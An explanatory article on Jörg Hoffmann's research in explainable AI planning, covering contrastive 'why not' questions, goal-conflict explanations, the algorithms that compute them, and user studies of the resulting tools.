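# Jörg Hoffmann on explainable AI planning and contrastive explanation

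## What is explainable planning, and what did Hoffmann and Magazzeni propose in 2019?

Explainable AI planning (XAIP) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a program can justify its plans to the people who approve them or carry them out. Jörg Hoffmann, a professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, completed his doctorate at Freiburg in 2002 and works mainly on automated planning. His university profile, *Jörg Hoffmann*, lists explainable and trusted AI as a recent focus.

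### A delivery problem

A planner is a program that computes a sequence of actions leading to given goals. It works from a formal model of the world, which lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires, and what each one changes.

Suppose a delivery van is at a depot with 10 units of fuel and four parcels, one each for a clinic, a post office, a bakery and a school. Driving from the depot to the clinic takes 3 units. From the clinic, it takes 1 unit to reach the post office and 4 to reach either the bakery or the school. Driving between the bakery and the school takes 6. There are no other roads. A state consists of the van's location, the parcels it still carries and its remaining fuel. The action "drive from the depot to the clinic" is possible only in states where the van is at the depot with at least 3 units left, and it moves the van to the clinic and uses 3 units of fuel.

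The clinic's parcel contains medicine, so its delivery is a hard goal, which every plan must achieve. The other deliveries are soft goals, which the dispatcher wants but can give up. The fuel sets the cost limit, and a plan is any action sequence that achieves all the hard goals within that limit.

The van cannot serve everyone, because even the shortest route that includes both the bakery and the school uses 13 units. Planning with too few resources to meet all the goals is called oversubscription planning. A planner might send the van to the clinic, on to the post office, back through the clinic and then to the bakery, using 9 units. The dispatcher may well ask why the school gets nothing.

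### Why people question plans

With four parcels, the dispatcher could work out the answer on paper. In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), David Smith, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, described a case where nobody could do that, the Mars Exploration Rover mission. During its first year, a roomful of geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to settle a rover's activities for the next day. Together they wanted more activities than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed.

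Smith was most interested in how the scientists worked out their goals by proposing options and examining them. They had no finished list at the start, and did not yet know what was achievable or how much they valued one goal against another. Smith wanted the planner involved from the beginning, as part of what is now called iterative planning, where the user inspects a plan, asks about it, changes the demands and gets a new plan. For example, a scientist might keep three activities from the first plan but insist that one of them happen before 4 pm.

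Some questions about a plan are fairly easy to answer. To explain why an activity is in the plan, a program can trace which later steps depend on it. "Why wasn't goal G chosen?" is harder, since nothing in the plan refers to G. For questions about an unmet preference, Smith suggested running the planner again with the preference enforced and comparing the two plans. The literature on plan explanation was then "surprisingly sparse". Smith thanked Hoffmann for comments on the paper and for pointing out its connection with preference elicitation, the study of how to find out what people want.

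On Smith's account, users may question a plan without being confused or distrustful. The scientists asked questions to help them decide what they wanted, and they needed to know which other wishes they would have to give up for each one.

### The 2019 overview

Seven years later, *Explainable AI Planning (XAIP)* (Hoffmann and Magazzeni, 2019) summarised a lecture for the Reasoning Web summer school in Bolzano, Italy. Daniele Magazzeni was then at King's College London. The text is six pages long, including references, and is best read as a primer that ends with a proposal. Hoffmann and Magazzeni wrote that completeness was "neither claimed nor intended", and they thought it too early for a conclusive division of the field.

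The demand for explainable AI arose in machine learning, where understandable reasons for a decision are hardest to get. Hoffmann and Magazzeni opened their paper by arguing that model-based techniques such as planning are "fundamentally better suited to providing explanations", because both their knowledge of the world and the reasoning behind their decisions are explicit. They offered no experiment or detailed comparison to support this. Their reason is good as far as it goes, because a program given the van's model can work out what would follow from a different choice. But the explicit model is only raw material for an explanation, since a dispatcher who has the full road table and the plan still has to do the reasoning that connects them.

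They then sorted existing research into four themes. The oldest is plan explanation, which helps people understand how a plan works. For example, a system by Bercher and colleagues helps a person assemble a home theatre and can give the reasons for each step. Contrastive explanation answers "Why A rather than B?" by giving reasons to prefer A to B, as when the dispatcher asks why the van goes to the bakery instead of the school.

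Human factors research concerns the people who receive the explanations. Manuela Veloso's group worked on putting a robot's experience into words for its users, and Zhang and colleagues trained a model of how people interpret plans to measure how predictable a plan is to them. In model reconciliation, the last theme, the planner and the user have different models of the world. If the dispatcher believes that a short road joins the bakery to the school, defending the plan will not help until someone corrects that belief. Hoffmann and Magazzeni acknowledged that some work, such as Smith's iterative planning, fits none of the four themes.

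A year later, in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) instead grouped explanations by what is being explained (the planning algorithm, the model or the plan) and treated "contrastive" as a property that an explanation in any of these groups might have. They also distinguished between the end user, the designer of the model and the designer of the algorithm, who need different explanations. On the suitability of model-based AI, they quoted the more cautious wording of the field's own workshop agenda, "arguably better suited".

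### Answering with one alternative plan

The most direct way to answer "Why A rather than B?" is to show the user a plan that includes B. Krarup, Cashmore, Magazzeni and colleagues worked out how to do this for a range of questions in *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning* (2019). In one of their examples, a robot must visit a set of waypoints joined by one-way connections. The planner's solution takes 19.80 time units, and in it the robot drives from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1 and straight back. That looks wasteful, and a user might ask why the robot makes the return move rather than leaving it out.

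The method first turns the question into a constraint, here a ban on the return move, and adds it to the planning model. To force an action into a plan instead, the program gives the action a fictitious effect, "this action has happened", and adds that fact to the goals, so that any plan reaching the goals must include the action. The planner then solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the two plans. Without the return move, the robot needs 20.81 time units, so the odd-looking detour saves about one unit.

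Sometimes no alternative exists. If the user asks why the robot does not go to waypoint 4 at a certain point, the program replays the plan up to that point, inserts the user's move and tries to plan the rest. The explanation is that no connection leads out of waypoint 4, so the robot could never finish its round.

In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), again including Magazzeni, put this procedure into a wrapper around the user's existing planner. The wrapper takes in the problem, the plan and the question, builds the restricted model, calls the planner, and checks the resulting plan against the original, unrestricted model before showing it. The user can then add a second question to the first, building a tree of alternative plans. They argue that in safety-critical work such as drilling oil wells, the people responsible for a plan already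 have a planner and a model they trust, and would not accept an explanation based on different ones.

An example from Cashmore and colleagues shows a weakness in their approach. Two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to store two pallets, and in the original plan Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting. The user asks why Tom does not pick it up. In the alternative plan, Tom picks it up, puts it straight back on the same shelf and drives off. The total time rises from 20.003 to 23.504, and the increase matches the time Tom spends lifting the pallet and setting it down. The plan includes the requested action, but the user does not learn what would happen if Tom actually carried the pallet. Cashmore and colleagues conceded that no user would find this satisfactory. They suspected that no way of writing the constraint could guarantee that the requested action would be useful.

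### From one plan to all plans

Hoffmann and Magazzeni objected more generally that the original plan and the alternative may differ in ways that have nothing to do with A or B. A planner makes many arbitrary choices as it searches, and these can affect which other actions appear in the plan and which soft goals it achieves. The user sees all the differences but cannot tell which ones B made necessary.

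The van example shows how this misleads. Asked for a plan that serves the school, a planner might return the route from depot to clinic to school, for 7 units. Compared with the original plan, this one drops the deliveries to the bakery and the post office, so the dispatcher wrongly concludes that serving the school means giving up both. The van could also stop at the post office on the way to the school, for 9 units, leaving out only the bakery.

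A published example has the same flaw. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, including Magazzeni and Smith, 2021) extended the earlier work into a long journal article. In its version of the warehouse, a user asks why Tom prepares a shelf when he does rather than at least eight minutes later. The alternative plan finishes 7.5 minutes later than the original. It also begins with Jerry preparing a shelf that neither pallet needs, and Tom starts on his own shelf about a minute later than the question required. Neither difference follows from the user's request, and Tom's extra wait accounts for part of the delay.

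Hoffmann and Magazzeni proposed replacing what they called an existential answer (there is a plan with B, and here it is) with a universal one, which states what holds in every plan with B. They describe plans by plan properties, yes-or-no features a user cares about, such as "the school gets its parcel". The answer to "Why not B?" lists the properties that every plan with B has and the current plan lacks. For the school, the only such property is that the bakery gets no parcel. The post office is not listed because some plans serve both the post office and the school. Hoffmann, Magazzeni and three colleagues had already presented the details at a 2019 workshop, with experiments on oversubscription planning, where the natural properties are the goals a plan achieves.

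A planner that always achieved as many soft goals as possible would remove part of the problem. It would have found the route by the post office, and the comparison would then have shown only the loss of the bakery. But planners often can't find optimal plans. Krarup and colleagues point out that no algorithm can solve every planning problem with numeric quantities. And where several plans are equally good, the planner's choice among them is still arbitrary. A single plan, even the best one, can prove that something is possible but not that a loss is unavoidable.

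### What a concrete plan offers

Magazzeni contributed to both approaches. Unlike the universal answer, a single alternative plan lets the user see how events unfold. In the shelf example, the user sees Jerry waiting with the pallet until Tom leaves the shelf. A statement that every plan with the later start finishes late would be more reliable, but the user would not learn from it that one robot blocks the other. The user can also adopt the alternative plan as it stands.

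A user who suspects that a plan is poor is sometimes right, and a better alternative plan proves it. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about standard test problems and gave the planner a few minutes for each. It found no plan in time for 86 of them. For each problem, the median extra wait compared with solving the original was under four seconds. On the harder problems, many of the added constraints led to better plans than the original because they happened to steer the search away from unpromising regions.

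The article also reports two user studies. In the first, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans: a family crossing a river, packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of the 168 questions, 151 were contrastive questions about decisions in the plan. The instructions for the second and third animations allowed only questions about the plan's actions and decisions, which made this result more likely. The first animation had no such restriction, but 65 of its 67 questions still began with "why". The most frequent type, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. Only 35 questions named another action that the person had expected instead. Most people, then, have no complete alternative in mind, so the planner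 has to make arbitrary choices to fill in the rest.

The second study had 20 volunteers in two groups of ten, who questioned the warehouse plan for as long as they found it useful. Both groups saw each alternative plan next to the original, but for one group the program also coloured the differences and highlighted the costs. That group asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group, and its median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3. Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about one in ten million for the difference in ratings. With ten people per group, their test statistic would give a p-value a few hundred times larger, so they evidently counted individual ratings rather than people, which overstates the certainty.

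Everyone in the study had an alternative plan, so the comparison tests only the highlighting. It also measures satisfaction rather than understanding. The comments from the highlighting group are perhaps more useful. People liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but several wanted the logic behind a decision or an argument for one choice over another, and one asked for the explanation "in the format of a sentence". A list of differences does not provide this. "Every plan that serves the school leaves out the bakery" comes closer, although it does not explain why the two deliveries conflict.

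Other researchers now tend to group the two approaches together. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, a 2025 paper on changes to the planning problem itself, cites both the 2019 overview and the work of Krarup and colleagues as explanations that highlight the differences between a plan and the user's alternative. This describes the work of Krarup and colleagues well, but not what Hoffmann and Magazzeni proposed.

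Research has meanwhile moved from describing the differences between plans to explaining their causes. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues treat the 2021 method as the source of the two plans and ask why one is worse than the other. If a delivery takes longer with truck 2 than with truck 1, "truck 2 takes a longer route" only describes the difference, while a weight limit on a bridge explains it. They asked 20 people to account for such differences and collected 160 explanations, of which 123 gave a cause. The instruction to "explain why" invited causes, but the other 37 explanations gave none. Among related methods, they list a 2022 paper by Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank, which explains conflicts between soft goals by finding which constraints to relax. For the van, that constraint is the fuel limit, because with 13 units of fuel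 it could deliver parcels to both the bakery and the school.

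## How can a planner answer "Why does the plan not do this?"

Hoffmann and Magazzeni proposed answering with what all the relevant plans have in common. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) added exact definitions and a way to compute the answers. Rebecca Eifler was Hoffmann's doctoral student, and Hoffmann and Magazzeni are among the co-authors. Like Smith, the team assumes that users find it hard to say in advance how much each soft goal is worth to them, so the program works out which combinations of goals are possible and leaves the user to weigh them against each other.

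### Exclusions and conflicts

A plan property p entails another property q if every plan with p also has q. Let Π be the set of all plans and M(p) the subset with property p. Then p entails q over Π if M(p) ⊆ M(q). This kind of entailment depends on the planning problem, unlike ordinary logical entailment. For example, serving the school entails leaving out the bakery only because the van has too little fuel for both.

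The most important entailments here are goal exclusions. An exclusion between two sets of soft goals, A and B, means that no plan can achieve every goal in both sets. If a user asks why the plan does not achieve all of A, the answer is that any plan that did would have to give up at least one goal in B.

Many exclusions are true but include irrelevant goals. For example, serving the school and the post office (A) rules out serving the bakery (B), but serving the school alone already does. An exclusion is as strong as possible when dropping any goal from A or B would make it false. A smaller A makes the exclusion apply to more plans, and a smaller B narrows down which goals those plans must give up.

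The strongest exclusions of the form "A rules out B" are precisely the ways of splitting a goal conflict into A and B. A goal conflict, or minimal unsolvable goal subset (MUGS), is a set of soft goals that no plan achieves in full, although each smaller subset is achievable. "A rules out B" means that no plan achieves all the goals in A and B together. If an exclusion holds but the combined set is not a conflict, some goal can be dropped from A or B while the rest remain impossible together, which gives a stronger exclusion. If the combined set is a conflict, dropping any goal leaves a set that some plan achieves, so the exclusion becomes false.

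### Three packages and 13 units of fuel

The paper's example has two trucks and three packages, P0, P1 and P2, which start at the same place and have different destinations. Truck T0 has 13 units of fuel and truck T1 has none. All three deliveries are soft goals. T0 can deliver any two of the packages but not all three, so the only conflict is the set of all three deliveries.

Suppose a user asks, "Why do you not deliver P0?" P0 then goes in A, and P1 and P2 go in B. The answer is that delivering P0 would mean giving up P1 or P2, and the user can decide which. If the user asks about P0 and P1 together, the answer is that P2 could not be delivered.

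If T0 has 16 units of fuel instead, more plans are possible, and some of them deliver all three packages. The conflict disappears, so delivering P0 no longer requires giving up anything.

The single conflict in the 13-unit version represents eight exclusions, counting those where A or B is empty. Eifler's (2025) dissertation, *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, which Hoffmann reviewed, rules out the empty question, leaving seven. In general, a conflict of n goals represents 2ⁿ − 1 exclusions, so storing the conflicts takes much less space than storing the exclusions.

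Eifler's answers also mention only goals that the user's current plan achieves. The requested goals may be impossible even on their own, they may require the user to give something up, or they may fit in without any loss. The last case arises if the van's plan covers only the clinic and the bakery, and the dispatcher asks about the post office, which the planner happened to leave out. The dispatcher can then insist on including it.

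### Finding the conflicts

To find the conflicts, Eifler and colleagues search through sets of soft goals and call a planner on each set to test whether any plan achieves all of it. One version starts with the full set and removes goals. If a set is achievable, so is every smaller set within it, and the search doesn't need to test those. If not, the search tries every set with one goal fewer. The conflicts are the unachievable sets that become achievable whichever goal is removed. With the three packages, the planner fails on the full set and succeeds on each of the three pairs, so four calls are enough.

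The other version starts with the empty set and adds goals as long as the resulting set is achievable. In the example, it has to test the empty set, three single deliveries and three pairs before the full set, which makes eight calls. Adding goals works better when even small sets are unachievable.

Both versions can take exponentially many calls. A task with n soft goals has 2ⁿ goal sets, which is more than a million for 20 goals. Each call can also be slow. Eifler proves that checking a single exclusion is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. No known algorithm does that quickly in every case. When the planner finds why the goals can't be reached from a situation, it can often reuse the reason on related goal sets, which saves some work.

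Answering one question takes less computation. The program turns the goals in the question into hard goals and looks for conflicts among the remaining soft goals. Each conflict is a possible B. Every goal in the question halves the number of sets, so with ten soft goals, a question about three of them leaves 128 sets instead of 1,024. Eifler and colleagues tested random questions about one to five goals and found that questions with more goals took less time and had shorter answers.

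Computing every conflict in advance lets the program answer any question almost at once. It can also check a user's selection of goals without planning, because a selection is achievable exactly when it contains no conflict. *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, 2026) reported that this check takes a few seconds. Computing a plan took 25 seconds on average in the paper's experiments, and sometimes as long as five minutes.

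### How large a task can be

Eifler and colleagues tested the search on 1,517 tasks from 45 domains, which are families of similar problems used in planning competitions. They made all the goals soft and set the cost limit at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 times the cost of the best known plan that achieves all the goals. The program had 30 minutes per task to find every conflict.

For comparison, they ran a standard optimal planner on the original tasks, which required finding the lowest-cost plan that achieves all the goals. The best version of the conflict search solved at least as many tasks as this planner in 37 domains at the tightest cost limit, 25 at the middle one and 16 at the loosest. A looser limit makes the analysis harder because there are more possible plans to consider. The same version solved at least as many tasks as a specialised oversubscription planner working under the same limits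 in 29, 18 and 22 domains, respectively.

These counts somewhat overstate the method's performance because they use the best of four versions for each domain. The best single version found all the conflicts in 1,026 tasks at the tightest limit, 714 at the middle one and 580 at the loosest, while the optimal planner solved 828. These results are still respectable for a program that has to identify every trade-off.

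The number of conflicts is usually small. In later experiments with faster algorithms, Eifler found that half the tasks the program could solve at all three cost limits had fewer than six or seven conflicts, depending on the limit. The largest number in the first paper was 3,060, in Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls from one room to another. The dissertation reports a Gripper task with 74,613.

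### Searching once instead of many times

The first method repeats a lot of work because each planner call explores the same world and differs only in the goals it looks for. Later in 2020, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, introduced two algorithms that explore this world only once.

One method goes through the states that the planner can reach within the cost limit and keeps a list of the largest sets of soft goals achieved so far. It skips a state if it can show that nothing new is reachable from there. The conflicts follow from the final list. For the van, the largest achievable sets are "post office and bakery" and "post office and school". An impossible set fits into neither, so it must include both the school, which the first set lacks, and the bakery, which the second lacks. The smallest such set contains only the bakery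 and the school, so these two goals conflict.

The other algorithm stores all reachable states in a binary decision diagram, a compressed representation that can be exponentially smaller than a list. It can then test a set of goals by checking whether any stored state satisfies them all, without further planning. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 1,517, in which each method found every conflict.

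| Cost limit | Search over goal sets | Single search over states | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,026 | 1,189 | 1,152 |
| 0.5 | 714 | 917 | 866 |
| 0.75 | 580 | 745 | 729 |

The first column contains the originally published results. The team later fixed a bug, which changed the results slightly but did not significantly affect the comparison. Each of the two new algorithms was the clear winner in a number of domains, but at the loosest limit both still failed on about half the tasks.

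### Preferences about how a plan works

Users also care about how a plan reaches its goals. A dispatcher may want two packages to travel in the same truck, or want to avoid a certain road. Eifler and colleagues turn such wishes into additional goals.

The simplest condition is that the plan uses at least one action from a given set. "The plan loads P1 into T0" is one example. "P1 and P2 use the same truck" combines such conditions: either T0 carries both, or T1 carries both. For each set, the program adds a marker to the model that switches on when the plan uses an action from that set. After the last ordinary action, the program evaluates the combination in a separate phase and records whether it is true. That record becomes a soft goal, and the search for conflicts works as before.

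In one version of the package example, T0 has 16 units of fuel and T1 has 7, and all three deliveries are hard goals. Six preferences about roads and shared trucks produce seven conflicts, each among three preferences. If a user asks why the plan does not avoid a busy road, one answer is that a single truck could then no longer deliver all the packages.

This technique cannot express order. Eifler and colleagues added properties written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "P0 arrives before P1" or "the plan loads P1 only once". The program translates each statement into a small automaton that follows the plan step by step, and treats reaching an accepting state at the end of the plan as a soft goal. In another example with packages, a user asks why P1 does not arrive before P2. The answer is that the plan would then have to load P1 more than once or T1 would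 have to use a particular road.

For properties that both techniques can express, the more general one needed little extra computation. Properties about order and frequency were harder. The analysis remained workable for about four or five of them at a time, but results varied widely between domains. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, the decision-diagram method solved ten tasks when each had one such property, three when each had five, and none when each had eight. In a domain about buying goods at markets, it solved eight tasks with ten properties each. The tasks were deliberately large, but a user with a dozen preferences could easily exceed these numbers of properties.

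### Trading certainty for size

Exact computation is infeasible for larger tasks. In 2024, Eifler, Fišer, Hoffmann and colleagues tried an approximation in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*. It uses an action policy, a function that maps each state to the next action. The policy was a neural network trained once for each domain. The program considers only plans that stay close to what the policy would do. One measure of closeness is the number of actions in which a plan departs from the policy. Another is how much less probable the policy rated an action than the action it rated most probable. The user can allow a greater distance and wait longer for a better answer.

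Within two minutes, the search found plans for 15% more tasks than a standard planner when it counted departures, and for 8% more when it used probabilities. However, the evaluation included some tasks from the policy's training. Their share ranged from 0% in several domains to 84% in one.

For conflicts, the policy's benefit depended on the size of the task. On tasks small enough for an exact answer, running the ordinary search and stopping it early approached that answer faster than using the policy in 9 of 12 domains. The policy usually reached the same accuracy after looking at fewer states, but it needed more time for each one. The policy did better on larger tasks. With the loosest cost limit, it recognised on average more than twice as many achievable goal combinations as the ordinary search after 30 minutes in four domains. Nobody knows the exact conflicts in these tasks, so the two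 methods can be compared only with each other. One of the domains models the unloading of Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft, and its largest tasks are of realistic size.

The drawback is that some reported conflicts do not exist, because the program may report that two goals are incompatible when it has not checked a plan that achieves both. When it reports that goals can be achieved together, it is always right, because it has found a plan that achieves them. An accurate answer must therefore say that the plan can achieve the goal only by giving up another goal or moving further from the policy.

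Every true conflict contains a conflict found this way. Eifler and colleagues instead state that every conflict found this way is part of a true one, but the van is a counterexample. If the policy drives from the clinic straight to the school, the van has 3 units of fuel left, too few to go anywhere else. A search that considers only this route would report the post office delivery as impossible, although the post office belongs to no true conflict.

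### What the answers leave out

Even an exact answer can be wrong about the real world if the model is inaccurate. If a road between the bakery and the school took 3 units of fuel, the van could serve both with exactly 10 units. A model without that road would still yield a correct proof that the two deliveries conflict, and the dispatcher would give up one of them unnecessarily. A statement about all plans fails if the model overlooks an opportunity, which is harder to notice than an overlooked obstacle that makes a single alternative plan fail, because nobody tries the missing option. Eifler and colleagues give approximate models as a reason for letting people inspect and criticise plans.

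Someone also has to choose the properties. If the dispatcher cares about getting the driver home by five but never enters this as a property, no answer will mention it. Entering everything that might matter doesn't solve this, because each additional property can double the work. Eifler and colleagues left the choice of properties as a new open problem. Eifler later tried to learn preferences from example plans that a user rates as good or bad, but tested this with simulated users. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model translates the formal explanations back for them.

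A complete list of conflicts can obscure a simpler explanation. In one task based on the card game Freecell, the goals are to finish clubs, spades, hearts and diamonds, and the conflicts are the four possible groups of three suits. If a user asks why the plan does not finish clubs and spades, the answer is that it could then finish neither hearts nor diamonds. This is true but makes clubs and spades sound special, when the plan can finish any two suits but no more.

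The same symmetry accounts for the 74,613 conflicts in Gripper. With a quarter of the optimal cost, the robot can move any five of the 22 balls but no six, and there are 74,613 ways to choose six balls from 22. "At most five balls" would replace the entire list. Eifler and colleagues thought a program should be able to detect such patterns automatically, but left this for future work.

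## Do these explanations help users, and what do users still ask?

Hoffmann's group built a web tool to find out whether people plan better when they can see goal conflicts. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes the tool and a first small trial.

### Using the tool

The user sees a list of soft goals in plain language and ticks the ones the next plan must achieve. A planner then looks for any plan that achieves the ticked goals and the hard goals. It ignores the other soft goals, although the plan may achieve some of them by chance. The tool lists the goals the plan achieves and the ones it misses. The user can click a missed goal to ask why, then change the selection and get a new plan.

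Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), illustrate the possible answers with Parent's Afternoon, a task they invented in which a parent has one afternoon for shopping, sports and driving various people around. If the user asks why the parent can't go shopping before sports, the answer is that this order would make it impossible to take a child to the music school. If the goal is involved in several conflicts, the tool lists them all, and the user has to give up one goal from each.

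Sometimes there is no obstacle, as when a user asks about bringing a friend to the sports centre and learns that this is possible in addition to the music school. This answer guarantees only the goals the user has ticked, so the next plan may lose a goal that the current one achieves by chance.

If no plan achieves all the ticked goals, the user can ask why. The tool then lists the conflicts among those goals. For example, the parent can't take the friend to the sports centre, the child to the music school and grandma to the supermarket all in one afternoon.

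### A pilot with six colleagues

The first version couldn't explain why a selection was impossible. Eifler and Hoffmann tried it out on six planning researchers from Hoffmann's group, and almost all started with an impossible selection. Most complained that they couldn't ask about it.

The task was to deliver packages with two trucks. Each goal was worth one to three points, the highest possible total was 14, and participants had at most ten rounds. Three of the six participants could ask questions, and all three reached 9 points, after 6.3 rounds on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five rounds with a low score, and Eifler and Hoffmann left this person out of the main comparison. The other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten rounds.

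The comparison is therefore between three people and two, whose results differed by half a point and a few rounds. All six already knew the method and worked in the group that had developed it. Eifler and Hoffmann called the study preliminary and considered the sample unsuitable for statistical analysis.

### The 2022 study

For the main study, Eifler and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They collected 100 runs for each of three tasks, half with explanations and half without. Participants received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that depended on their score, and had up to 30 minutes for the main problem. About half of them did all three tasks, always with the same version of the tool.

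| Task | Source of the conflicts | Soft goals | Conflicts | Advantage with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | Opening and pick-up times | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Transport | Fuel | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| Rovers | Resources and time windows | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The group with explanations had a higher average score at every point in all three tasks. In Transport, both groups progressed similarly at first, but the group without explanations levelled off sooner. In Rovers, the group with explanations started faster, but the other group caught up. After 30 minutes, the p-value for the difference in average scores was 0.88, so there is no evidence of a lasting benefit in that task.

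Eifler and colleagues attribute the Rovers result to inexperience with the tool. Among people with explanations, those who had already done another task scored higher in Rovers than newcomers. But the researchers had invited back only people who made meaningful progress the first time, as Schmalz and colleagues later described, so the returning participants may have been better at such tasks. Even among returning participants, the advantage of having explanations was not significant.

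The difficulty of the tasks may also have mattered. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues had reported a 2021 version of the study with 40 people per task. They suspected that Transport was slightly too easy, so people could score well without help, and that Rovers was slightly too hard for crowd-workers even with help.

People who received explanations rated them about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task. Eifler's dissertation also reports that the two groups found the tasks about equally difficult and showed no clear difference in confidence about which goals could go together. People with explanations did not clearly feel that they understood the task better, so the evidence that explanations improve understanding comes from the scores.

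### Weaknesses in the design

Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start. Eifler and colleagues then excluded everyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, and anyone in either group who didn't complete the study properly. According to the dissertation, this removed 31 of the 139 recruits in the explanation group and 5 of the 92 in the other group.

Eifler and colleagues wanted usable data, so they excluded participants who could ask for explanations but never did. They thought the tool's complexity and the short time people spent on it might explain why some never asked. But these participants may well have been the least motivated, and similar people stayed in the other group. The results therefore apply to people who use the explanations, and probably overstate the benefit of just making them available. Comparing all participants as originally assigned would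 have avoided this problem.

Another weakness is that every goal was worth a fixed number of points, although the method is meant for people who can't say in advance how much each goal matters to them. Eifler and Hoffmann had acknowledged this contradiction in 2020. Their reason for using points was that crowd-workers don't care which package arrives, so they need another incentive to look for a good plan. Points also make it possible to compare results.

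Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, so participants still had to work out the conflicts to score well. This makes the scores a fair test of whether people can find good combinations of goals. But Eifler and colleagues point out that existing programs could have found the best combination directly. Smith's Mars scientists, by contrast, were still deciding what they wanted, and the study doesn't show whether explanations help with that.

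No domain experts took part either. The 2021 paper describes NASA employees as the perfect participants for Rovers, but they couldn't take part for administrative reasons. Eifler adds in her dissertation that experts are hard to recruit for such abstract research and argues that a general test of usefulness doesn't need them. Experts would probably put more effort into a difficult task and get more out of the answers, but they may already know the most important conflicts from experience.

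Because the comparison group had no explanations, the study can't show whether a list of conflicts helps more than a single alternative plan of the kind Krarup and colleagues generate. Eifler and Hoffmann had suggested in 2020 combining the two methods and finding out which works better in which situation.

### What participants asked for

At the end of the study, Eifler and colleagues asked the participants who had received no explanations which ones they would have liked. Of 161 usable answers, 16% were about conflicts between goals. The researchers took this as a sign that people find such explanations natural. That is plausible, although these participants had just spent up to half an hour running into impossible combinations of goals.

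Almost as many answers, 14%, were questions about the planning model. People wanted to know whether one truck could leave a package for the other to pick up, or whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson. A list of conflicts can't answer such questions because it doesn't explain the rules of the task. In 2021, Eifler and colleagues attributed these questions mostly to how little time people had spent learning the rules, but they also saw a gap in research on explainable planning. Model reconciliation is meant to correct such misunderstandings.

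Some people who had explanations misread them. Three participants in the 2021 version weren't sure whether achieving a goal meant giving up one of the other goals in a conflict or all of them. The paper's answer is "all", but giving up one is enough, as in the example with three packages and 13 units of fuel.

Another participant asked why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. Answering that requires a reason for the conflicts themselves.

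### Why do the goals conflict?

In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (2022), Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann explain a conflict between soft goals by identifying the smallest change that would remove it. The change loosens a limit on time or resources, for example by giving a rover more energy.

In their example, a rover collects samples and uploads the data to a satellite. It can start an upload only between time 4 and time 6, so it cannot upload the data from both sample S0 and sample S2. The program considers all 25 windows, including the original, that open between 0 and 4 and close between 6 and 10. It looks for windows that remove the conflict and contain no smaller window that also does.

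The smallest windows that would work for the satellite link are 1 to 6 and 4 to 7, and the program reports both because neither contains the other. The link would have to open three units earlier or close one unit later. A window from 3 to 7 would also work, but the program leaves it out because closing at 7 is enough by itself. Closing later is the smaller change, but opening earlier might be easier to arrange, and only the user can judge that.

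The simplest way to compute these answers is to analyse every loosened version of the task separately and compare the conflicts. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann found two ways to save work, both relying on the fact that loosening a limit never rules out a plan that worked before:

- Internal Constraint Reuse (ICR) starts with the tightest limit and records which combinations of goals are achievable. It passes this record on to the looser versions, where it skips any state that can't lead to a new combination.
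- Search Space Reuse (SSR) sets aside the states that are out of reach under the current limit. When the limit loosens, it continues from those states and doesn't have to start again. It can skip a state only if that state would be useless even under the loosest limit.

The table adds up the results for the domains with each kind of limit. A task counts as solved if the program found the conflicts for every loosened version within two hours.

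| Limit | Tasks | Separate analysis | ICR | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (4 domains) | 160 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Time windows (3 domains) | 408 | 205 | 220 | 293 |

A longer time window usually adds few new states, so continuing the old search is worthwhile. But more fuel or energy lets the planner add actions and combine them in many new orders. SSR then has to store too many states, and it ran out of memory in three of the four resource domains. ICR solved at least as many tasks as the separate analysis in every domain.

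These experiments loosened only one resource or one time window at a time, so they would find no answer if a rover needed both more energy and a longer window. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann didn't test the explanations on users, and they left it to future work to identify automatically which changes are relevant to a user. The range of changes considered matters in practice, because a satellite's orbit may fix the upload window while the mission team can still recharge the battery for longer.

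### Charts, and doing without plans

In 2026, Schmalz and colleagues, including Hoffmann, returned to the original tool at *HAXP*, an ICAPS workshop on explainable planning in Dublin. They asked whether people with access to the conflicts still need example plans. The tool in the 2022 study showed only the goals a plan achieved, not the plan itself, and a program can check a selection of goals against the stored conflicts without planning. The researchers also tried replacing the long lists of conflicts with a chart that shows how many conflicts each goal belongs to and which pairs of goals appear together most often.

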